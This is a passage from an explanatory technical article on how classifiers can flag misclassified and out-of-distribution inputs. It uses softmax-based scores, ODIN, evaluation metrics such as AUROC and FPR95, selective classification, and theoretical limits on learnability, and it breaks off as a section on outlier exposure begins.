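# Detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs with softmax scores and outlier exposure

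## The problem and how detectors are measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs labels every image "cat" or "dog", even a photograph of an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and add that the classifier may be highly confident, because the airplane may happen to have the features that separate cats from dogs. The user then sees a label and a high confidence score, just as for a real cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe such classifiers as failing silently. They worry that a diagnostic model could give confident answers on difficult cases that it should pass to a doctor.

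Research on silent failure deals with two tasks. Misclassification detection, also known as failure prediction, means flagging familiar inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, such as a cat that resembles those in the training set but is labeled "dog". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging unfamiliar kinds of input, such as an airplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier. A better classifier might label the cat correctly, but it could not label the airplane correctly because neither "cat" nor "dog" is right.

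### From logits to a score

A neural network classifier first computes one raw number for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For a logit $z_k$ belonging to class $k$, the softmax value is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and rabbit, and an image gets the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the softmax values are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a lot because the exponential grows fast. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 5 increases the probability of cat from 84.4% to 93.6%.

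The simplest detectors use one number from this calculation. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the softmax value of the predicted class, here 84.4%. The max logit is the largest logit, here 4. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, here 4.17. The energy itself has the opposite sign. For all three scores, a low value counts as suspicious. They are post-hoc methods, meaning that they can be computed from a trained classifier without retraining it.

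Outlier exposure (OE) does change the training. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) also train the classifier to give near-uniform probabilities on a second dataset, the auxiliary outliers. In the example, that would be about a third for each animal. They keep the auxiliary outliers separate from the OOD test data. Otherwise the test would only measure whether the classifier had learned to recognize outliers it had already seen.

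### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one, though researchers often use the terms more loosely. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition in earlier work and wrote their own. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. For example, a car is OOD for a collection of labelled animal pictures because the pair "car image, car label" never occurs there. Two overlapping bell curves don't meet this definition, because each gives some probability to every interval. Li and colleagues still use such a pair as a toy example of in-distribution and OOD data.

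Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, as when a cat-dog classifier is given an airplane. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but look different, as when a model trained on handwritten characters is given typed ones. Whether a detector should flag covariate shifts is a matter of convention, and the convention has changed. To test a speech recognizer, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) mixed airport and street noise into the recordings and counted the result as OOD, although the spoken words were the same. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because the classifier should still recognize it as a dog. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for OOD detection, likewise treats every input without a semantic shift as in-distribution. A detector that flags blurry dogs would therefore do well under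 the 2016 convention but badly under the later one.

Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far OOD inputs plainly do not. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "truck" and "bird". Photographs from its sister collection CIFAR-100, which has a "pickup truck" class, are near, while house numbers from the SVHN collection are far. Near inputs can be the dangerous ones. The paper gives the example of a diagnostic system that assigns a new disease to a known class with high confidence, leading to a fatal choice of treatment.

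People can misjudge near cases too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched for outliers in ImageNet-1k, a standard photograph collection with a thousand classes. They found a Denison barb, a small fish outside those classes, labelled "electric ray".

The line between near and far OOD data varies between papers and even between datasets. Zhang and colleagues draw it by image content for CIFAR-10. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1k are so varied that resemblance is hard to judge. They therefore draw the line there by how well existing detectors do on each outlier collection, so "near" means little more than "hard for current methods". *COOkeD* defines near OOD data as having only a semantic shift, and far OOD data as having a strong covariate shift as well.

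### A threshold and ten inputs

A detector combines a score with a threshold. It flags an input if the score falls on the suspicious side of the threshold and accepts it otherwise. The list below shows ten invented inputs in order of their MSP, six familiar and four outliers.

| Input | MSP | Kind | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | familiar | right |
| 2 | 0.97 | familiar | right |
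| 3 | 0.95 | familiar | wrong |
| 4 | 0.92 | outlier | no right answer |
| 5 | 0.90 | familiar | right |
| 6 | 0.85 | familiar | right |
| 7 | 0.70 | outlier | no right answer |
| 8 | 0.60 | outlier | no right answer |
| 9 | 0.55 | familiar | wrong |
| 10 | 0.40 | outlier | no right answer |

With a threshold of 0.80, the detector flags inputs 7 to 10, catching three of the four outliers and raising one false alarm. With a threshold of 0.93, it catches all four but raises three false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the right choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

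Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich test with one outlier for every five familiar inputs, so a detector that never flags anything would be right 83% of the time. Researchers therefore mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold varies across its full range. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar input, with ties counting as half.

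The toy list has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one familiar input and one outlier. Outlier 4 has a lower MSP than three of the familiar inputs, outliers 7 and 8 are each lower than five, and outlier 10 is lower than all six. So 19 of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 79%. Chance would give 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate 70% to 80% as "fair" on a rough scale that they call debatable and imprecise.

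AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on all possible data exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. For example, squaring every MSP in the table would not change the 79% AUROC. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that a prediction with an MSP of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right.

The same column of numbers can also be used to detect misclassifications, this time with only the six familiar inputs. The right answer has the higher MSP in six of the eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC for this task is 75%. Input 9 is familiar but misclassified, so flagging it counts as a false alarm in outlier detection and a success in misclassification detection. The flag is useful either way to an operator who only wants to know which answers to distrust.

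The AUROC does not depend on how common outliers are. If every familiar input in the table appeared ten times, the AUROC would still be 79%. But at the threshold that catches all four outliers, the precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, would drop from 4 in 7 to 4 in 34. The recall is the share of outliers that the detector catches. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does depend on how common outliers are. Averaging the precision at each outlier caught gives 75% for the original table, while a random detector would get about 40%, the proportion of outliers in the list. The AUPR also depends on which group the detector is meant to find, so Hendrycks and Gimpel report it twice, once for each group.

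### Two meanings of FPR95

A detector can score well on average over all thresholds and still perform poorly at the one threshold a working system uses. Papers therefore also report the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95% (FPR95), and lower values are better. However, papers use the name FPR95 for two different quantities.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat outliers as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector falsely flags when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers. The toy list has only four outliers, so the detector must catch all of them, which means flagging every input with an MSP of 0.92 or less. Three of the six familiar inputs have an MSP below 0.92, so the FPR95 is 50%.

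Bitterwolf et al. and Li et al. treat familiar inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. To reach 95% on the toy list, the detector must accept all six familiar inputs, the lowest of which has an MSP of 0.55. At that threshold, it also accepts three of the four outliers, so the FPR95 is 75%.

So the same detector on the same list scores 50% or 75%, depending on which convention the reader applies. The two numbers can differ because the outliers that look most familiar set the threshold under the first convention, while the familiar inputs that look strangest set it under the second. An uninformative detector scores about 95% under both.

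Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed that papers on OOD detection cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so. They proposed labeling FPR95 with the subscript "OOD" for the first convention and "ID" for the second. The confusion continued in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, which treats outliers as the positives but sets the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the familiar data correctly. Read literally, this would fix the false positive rate at 5% for every detector, so the number in its results is presumably the share of outliers accepted. Both conventions were still in use in 2026. Rozumnyi and colleagues count outliers accepted, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn by trial and error, counts clean inputs flagged.

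The second convention is easier for an operator to use. Operators have plenty of familiar data and can find the threshold that accepts 95% of it before the system goes into use. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of outliers requires a sample of the outliers the system will encounter, which operators usually lack. The first convention is still useful because it measures how many false alarms would come with catching nearly all outliers.

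The choice between AUROC and FPR95 can also change which detector ranks first, though perhaps not often. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the same detector is best on both measures for eight of nine types of anomaly. For the ninth, the detector with the lowest FPR95 does not have the highest AUROC.

### Risk and coverage

Misclassification detection can also be evaluated through selective classification, which lets a classifier decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies this to cervical screening, where the system keeps the predictions with the highest top-class probability and defers the rest. Lowering the probability threshold takes the system from answering almost nothing to answering everything, which traces the risk-coverage curve.

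The six familiar inputs in the table give such a curve. Answering only the most confident one or two produces no errors. Answering three includes the mistake made with 0.95 confidence, which raises the error rate to 33%. The rate falls to 25% at four answers and 20% at five, then returns to 33% when the classifier answers all six. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these six rates, 18.6%, and lower is better. A perfect ordering, with both mistakes at the bottom, would have given 8.9%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the average as the expected error rate at a randomly chosen coverage.

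Unlike the AUROC, the AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. This suits users, who care about the errors that get through, not whether good ranking or good classification prevented the others. The AURC also avoids a flaw in the AUPR, which is perfect for error detection when a classifier is always wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel ask researchers to report accuracy alongside the AUPR for this reason.

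In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that the AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. In the toy example, the mistake at 0.95 enters the average four times, divided by 3, 4, 5 and 6 answers in turn, while the mistake at 0.55 enters once, divided by 6. The first therefore weighs 5.7 times as much as the second. Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which instead averages the number of accepted mistakes divided by all inputs, including those the classifier declined. Under the AUGRC, the first mistake weighs 4 times as much as the second, because it counts at four steps of the curve and the second counts at one.

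When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the new measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of them. They object to averaging selective risk over all thresholds, but they keep it for systems with a fixed threshold, where a patient may reasonably ask how often accepted predictions are wrong.

### Where the problem comes from

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than deep learning. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C.-K. Chow in 1957 and states what is now called Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of 0.2. The expected penalty for answering is one minus the top probability, so answering is better when that probability is above 0.8 and rejecting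 is better when it is below. Thresholding the MSP applies the same rule with the softmax value in place of the true probability. Chow's rule is optimal for true probabilities, but that doesn't guarantee it is optimal for softmax values.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, divide the later work into ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the model cannot recover the right label, and novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. These roughly match today's tasks of detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. They also describe a forerunner of the max logit, proposed by De Stefano and colleagues in 2000, who argued that an input must differ from the training data if it leaves all of a network's output neurons weakly active. They therefore rejected inputs for which the most active output neuron fell below a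 threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues caution that this method relies on an assumption about the network and is not guaranteed to reject every novel input.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1969 definition from statistics, which describes outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest, and notes that "markedly" is vague. Several research fields study related problems. Anomaly detection allows for some abnormal examples in the training data, whereas novelty detection assumes there are none. Open-set recognition trains a classifier on some of the classes in a dataset and tests it on all of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that these fields developed in isolation and that the term "OOD detection" emerged only in 2017.

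In a 2016 paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that wrong answers and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs tend to have a lower maximum softmax probability (MSP) than correct answers, and they proposed the MSP as a baseline detector. They also set out standard tasks in vision, language and speech, with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) as common measures. They asked anyone with a new detector to compare it with the MSP of the same classifier.

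## Theory: what a classifier's own outputs can reveal

The MSP is one of several scores an operator can compute from a classifier's logits. Each alternative keeps different information from the logits, so each detects different kinds of bad input.

### Four scores from the same logits

Entropy is a fourth common score besides the MSP, the max logit and the energy score. For $K$ classes with logits $z_k$ and softmax values $p_k$, the formulas are

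$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

$$\text{max logit} = \max_k z_k, \qquad \text{energy score} = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Here they are for four inputs to a classifier with three classes.

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Max logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 93.6% | 0.27 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (9, 6, 5) | 93.6% | 0.27 | 9 | 9.07 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 99.99% | 0.001 | 10 | 10.00 |
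| (10, 10, 0) | 50.0% | 0.69 | 10 | 10.69 |

Entropy measures how evenly the classes share the probability. It is zero when one class has all of it and $\log K$ when every class has the same amount, so a detector treats high entropy as suspicious. With two classes, entropy and the MSP always rank inputs the same way. With three, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% have an entropy of 1.04, compared with 0.69 in the last row, although the MSP is 50% in both cases. The difference may be small in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a measure closely related to entropy, the divergence of the softmax values from a uniform distribution, and its results closely followed those of the MSP.

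The first two rows have the same MSP because their logits differ only by a constant. Adding $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k.$$

The max logit and the energy score both rise by 5. This helps if a network tends to give familiar inputs larger logits overall. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the energy score, gives an example in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned almost the same MSP to a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and a house number from SVHN (0.99). Their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

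They explain the difference with an identity:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \text{max logit} - \text{energy score}.$$

Familiar inputs tend to have a high max logit and a high energy score, so the subtraction removes part of the signal.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. In an energy-based model, the log of an input's probability density equals the energy score plus a constant. But ordinary training does not turn a classifier into such a model. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the right class, and adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes the energy score but not the loss. Two networks could therefore have the same loss on every input and completely different energy scores, unless the training loss includes the energy. Training does tend to raise the energy score on familiar inputs. For example,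 if the first class is right for the logits (4, 1, 0), a small training step on those logits raises the first one, lowers the other two and increases the energy score. But this tendency is not a guarantee, so whether the score works is an empirical question.

If an online service returns only softmax values, its customers cannot recover the additive constant in the logits, so they cannot compute the max logit or the energy score.

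### When similar classes share the probability

The last row of the table shows a different problem with the MSP. Suppose the classes are "husky", "malamute" and "teapot", and a clear photograph of a sled dog gets the logits 10, 10 and 0. The dog is familiar, but its MSP is only 50% because the two breeds split the probability. With only one of those breeds among the classes, it would have been nearly 100%. An unfamiliar object with the logits (4, 1, 0) would have an MSP of 93.6%, so it would look more familiar than the dog. With ten equally plausible breeds, the dog's MSP would fall to 10%.

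Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the max logit for this reason, since it stays at 10 however many similar classes there are. They tested it on networks trained on ImageNet-21K, a photograph collection with thousands of classes, using species outside those classes as outliers. The max logit raised three networks' AUROC, averaged over ten groups of species, by about eight points to roughly 62%. The splitting of probability was therefore part of the problem, but removing it still left a weak detector.

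They suggest that something similar happens when a network classifies every pixel in a street scene. The MSP dips at the edge between two objects because the prediction is shifting from one class to another. The max logit can stay level through this shift, which may be why it raises fewer false alarms there.

An MSP of 50% on the sled dog is still the right score for catching wrong answers, though. If the classifier cannot tell a husky from a malamute, half of its answers on such photographs will be wrong, and a max logit of 10 would flag none of them. In a large comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) found that scores based on probabilities, including the MSP, did best at catching misclassified familiar inputs. Under stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of a network's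 internal features did best on convolutional networks. Li and colleagues, who supplied the airplane example, object more fundamentally that scores of this kind don't measure whether an input is out-of-distribution.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the MSP but changed the way to compute it. Their method, ODIN, works on an already trained classifier:

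1. Divide all the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. Call the largest resulting value $S(x;T)$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log S(x;T)$ with respect to the image, which tells how a small change to each pixel would change the score.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score: $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S(x;T))$.
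4. Run the changed image through the classifier, compute $S(\tilde{x};T)$, and flag the input if this value is below the threshold.

The label still comes from the original image.

Dividing by a temperature looks harmless, since it never changes which class is on top. But it can change the order of two inputs. Take the classes dog, cat and truck, and compare a dog photograph with the logits (10, 8, 0) and an outlier with the logits (10, 7, 7). At $T=1$, the dog gets 88.1% and the outlier 90.9%, so the outlier looks more familiar. At $T=1000$, all the softmax values are close to a third, but now the dog is ahead, with 33.47% against 33.40%. For large $T$,

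$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_k (z_{\max} - z_k)},$$

so the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others. At $T=1$ the closest rival matters most.

Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real network. On a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the one for "dog", while the logit for "truck" was far lower. On an unfamiliar image, one logit was large and the rest were close together. A familiar class resembles some classes and not others, and a high temperature keeps this from lowering the score. The formula above contains only differences between logits, so temperature alone still cannot separate (4, 1, 0) from (9, 6, 5). Salehi and colleagues' description of a very large temperature as returning the score to logit space is therefore only partly true.

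For a small $\varepsilon$, the change to the pixels raises $\log S$ by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. This helps detection because familiar images tended to have larger gradients than outliers with the same score, so their scores rose more. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

ODIN cut the share of outliers accepted from 34.7% to 4.3% on one DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped photographs from TinyImageNet as outliers and the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. It helped much less with outliers close to the training data. On a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, with the other 20 as outliers, the share accepted fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

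ODIN also needs more than the other scores do. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) point out in *IGEOOD* that the temperature step needs only the classifier's outputs, while the pixel step needs gradients and so access to the network itself. The user must also choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. Liang and colleagues chose them using 1,000 held-out images from each outlier collection, which an operator facing unknown outliers would not have. They report that the choice of outliers for tuning made little difference. Hendrycks and colleagues still left ODIN out of their comparison because of the tuning, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) replaced the search for $\varepsilon$ with one that uses no OOD data.

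### Why a threshold on the MSP catches errors

The earlier example of Chow's rule had a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a rejection. The same reasoning works for any rejection penalty $c$. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. The best answer is the most likely class, and giving it is cheaper than rejecting exactly when

$$\max_k \eta_k(x) > 1 - c.$$

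The overall expected loss is an average over inputs, so a rule that minimizes the expected loss for each input also minimizes the overall expected loss.

Chow's rule is also the best one for an operator who has not weighed errors against rejections but wants the system to answer a certain share of inputs. Any other rule that answers equally many inputs must answer some below Chow's threshold and reject equally many above it. Swapping the two groups cannot increase the expected number of errors, because every input above the threshold is at least as likely to get a right answer as any below it. For example, if three groups of 100 inputs have top probabilities of 95%, 80% and 60%, answering the first two gives about 25 errors, while answering the first and last gives about 45.

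If the softmax values equal the true probabilities, the MSP is the quantity in Chow's rule, and no other score can beat it at catching errors. Entropy can do worse. For example, it ranks probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% as safer than 55%, 22.5% and 22.5%, although the first prediction is more likely to be wrong. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) note in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that under the usual training loss the softmax value is an estimate of the class probability. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the network and the data.

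### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers with an MSP of 0.9 are correct. Ranking answers well only requires right answers to have higher scores than wrong ones, and a classifier can do either without the other. If it is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for catching errors is 50%, no better than chance. If it gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, its AUROC is perfect, but it is poorly calibrated because every answer with a confidence of 0.98 is wrong.

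Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities when the threshold is calculated from the penalties for errors and rejections. If an overconfident classifier outputs 0.99 where the true probability is 0.9, and 0.9 where it is 0.6, the earlier threshold of 0.8 accepts both kinds of input, and the classifier gets 40% of the second kind wrong. But the inputs are still ranked correctly, so an operator with some labeled data could notice the errors and raise the threshold to, say, 0.95, which gives the same decisions as Chow's rule with the true probabilities. More generally, if the MSP is a strictly increasing function of the true top probability, a suitable threshold gives optimal decisions.

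Hendrycks and Gimpel criticized softmax confidence but still recommended the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for detecting errors, because a classifier can be too confident in its wrong answers and still usually be more confident in its right ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their classifier gave its wrong answers a mean confidence of 86%, yet the MSP separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 97%. On CIFAR-100, the wrong answers had a mean confidence of only 66%, but the AUROC was lower, at 87%. High confidence on errors doesn't prove bad calibration, since a calibrated classifier also makes a few confident mistakes. Random noise gives clearer evidence of overconfidence because no digit is the right answer. The MNIST classifier gave noise images a mean confidence of 91%, but the MSP still separated them from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

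Temperature scaling is used for both calibration and out-of-distribution detection, but Salehi and colleagues note that calibration uses a much lower temperature than ODIN does. At $T=1000$, the softmax values are all close to $1/K$ and are no longer meaningful as probabilities, although they may rank inputs better.

### Inputs from outside the known classes

Chow's derivation assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. The probabilities $\eta_k(x)$ sum to one, so a cat-and-dog classifier must divide all of the probability between "cat" and "dog", even for an airplane. The training data don't determine this split, because they contain no airplanes and so no term of the training loss depends on the network's output for one.

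The missing quantity is easy to write down. If unfamiliar inputs can occur, the probability that answer $k$ is right is

$$P(\text{familiar} \mid x) \times \eta_k(x),$$

and the MSP estimates only the second factor. By Bayes' rule, the first factor is

$$P(\text{familiar} \mid x) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\, f_{\text{in}}(x)}{(1-\alpha)\, f_{\text{in}}(x) + \alpha\, f_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of outliers among all inputs, and $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the probability densities of familiar inputs and outliers. Suppose an input has an MSP of 93.6%, one input in ten is an outlier, and inputs like this one are 50 times as common among outliers as among familiar data. The chance that it is familiar is then about 15%, and the chance that the answer is right about 14%. If outliers never look like this input, the chance is 93.6%. The classifier's output is the same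 in both cases.

A detector for outliers therefore has to estimate the first factor, the probability that an input is familiar, at least roughly from familiar data. *Generalized ODIN* is designed to do this directly by replacing the fixed temperature with a learned function of the input. The function's detection results suggest that it may partly estimate this probability. The MSP can detect outliers only if the network happens to give them lower maximum probabilities than familiar inputs.

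### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a large class of networks becomes more confident as inputs move far away from the training data. The theorem covers networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function $\max(0,t)$, with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and with max or average pooling. For almost any input $x$, multiplying $x$ by a growing number $\beta$ makes the softmax value of some class approach 100%.

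The proof uses the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray that starts at the origin and passes through $x$ eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate as $\beta$ grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one logit eventually exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit.

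Suppose the two leading logits on such a ray are $2\beta + 1$ and $1.9\beta + 3$, so the gap between them is $0.1\beta - 2$. At $\beta = 20$ the classes are tied, and at $\beta = 100$ the gap is 8, which gives the first class 99.97% of the probability the two share. A higher temperature only raises the $\beta$ at which the first class dominates. With $T=1000$ the split at $\beta = 100$ is close to even, but at $\beta = 100{,}000$ the first class again has more than 99.99%.

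The theorem requires that no region have two classes whose logits respond identically to the input, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely to fail in a normally trained network. More importantly, it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Image pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs. It is more worrying for unbounded measurements, such as a sensor reading that a fault has made a thousand times too large.

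Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This follows from the theorem for the MSP, but for the max logit and the energy score it depends on the direction. If the fastest-growing logit increases along the ray, both scores also increase, and the input looks more and more like in-distribution data. If all the logits decrease, both scores fall, and a detector that uses either score could flag the input even though the MSP is near 100%.

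A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centered on the training examples, $\sum_l a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the probabilities nearly uniform. Hein and colleagues calculate the distance required. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, every probability is within one percentage point of 10% when the input is at least about 2.2 units from the nearest training example. They know of no similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks and call finding one an important open problem.

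### Whether any detector can succeed

A different network or a better score could fix some of these failures, but not all of the difficulty, because familiar data alone don't determine what OOD inputs will be like. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm that trains only on familiar data is guaranteed to find a good detector. They call OOD detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best detector in a fixed set, such as all networks of a certain size, as the training sample grows. The error must approach this level at a guaranteed rate for every permitted pair of familiar and OOD distributions.

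If every pair of distributions is permitted, OOD detection is not learnable for any set of detectors that offers a real choice. The main obstacle is overlap between familiar inputs and outliers. Suppose half of the familiar inputs are of type A and half are of type B, while all outliers are of type B. Accepting B lets every outlier through, but rejecting B also rejects half of the familiar inputs. If 10% of inputs are outliers, accepting B gives an error rate of 10% and rejecting it gives 45%. If half are outliers, the error rates are 50% and 25%. Rejecting B becomes the better choice once outliers exceed a third of all inputs, but the training data contain no information about that share.

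OOD detection can be unlearnable even when the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap. Suppose an algorithm has seen a thousand photographs of dogs, and a new photograph matches none of them exactly. The sample fits both the possibility that the new photograph comes from the same distribution and the possibility that it comes from an OOD distribution occupying the gaps between the training photographs. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable in this setting if the set of detectors the algorithm can choose from meets three conditions: every input is flagged by some detector in the set, the set has a finite VC dimension (a limit on its flexibility), and there is no limit on how many different inputs its detectors can accept. Ordinary neural networks meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. A longer version of the paper, *On the Learnability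 of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for the AUROC, so the problem is not just one of choosing a threshold.

Several added assumptions restore learnability:

- **A short list of familiar distributions.** If only finitely many are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best result on the familiar data and on every permitted OOD distribution at once.
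- **No empty regions.** If familiar and OOD inputs together cover a limited space fairly evenly, a region without familiar examples in a large sample must belong to the outliers. Detection is then learnable, provided that the set contains a perfect detector and has limited flexibility.
- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap, large enough networks can learn to detect outliers, including with the MSP, a temperature-scaled MSP or the energy score.

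Digital images satisfy the last assumption, but this offers little practical reassurance because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32 by 32 color images. Fang and colleagues regard their results as theoretical support for the MSP, ODIN and the energy score. That support is limited, because the theorems show that some algorithm can choose network weights that make these scores work, not that ordinary classifier training will find such weights.

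Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether requiring a guaranteed rate was too strict. They also considered a weaker goal, in which the algorithm may keep drawing samples until it has enough for the case at hand. Even under this goal, they found that separate regions for familiar and OOD data are not enough to make OOD detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They also found that other assumptions do help.

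| Assumption about familiar and OOD data | Learnable with as many samples as the case needs? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regions | no | no |
| A gap of known size between the regions | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a limited diameter |
| Separate regions, and a smooth density for one of the two | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a limited diameter |
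| Separate regions, and a convex familiar region | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
| Separate regions, a convex familiar region, and a density for the familiar data | yes | no |

If outliers are always more than a distance $\tau$ from familiar inputs, an algorithm can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the training sample grows. But covering the familiar inputs can take an enormous number of examples, such as billions if they fill a ten-dimensional cube ten times as wide as $\tau$.

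A gap generally separates far OOD data from familiar data, and Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in that case under suitable conditions. Near OOD data may overlap with familiar data, and they call the feasibility of detecting it an open question. These are all worst-case results, so they do not predict how often a detector will fail on ordinary photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri think that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case. These results do rule out a detector that works on all OOD data, at least for algorithms that train only on familiar data. Fang and colleagues leave out methods that train on auxiliary outliers because they consider access to such data a strong assumption.

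## Theory: what training on outliers teaches a classifier

Outlier exposure uses a collection of auxiliary outliers as a stand-in for the unknown outlier distribution $f_{\text{out}}$ and adds a second term to the training loss:

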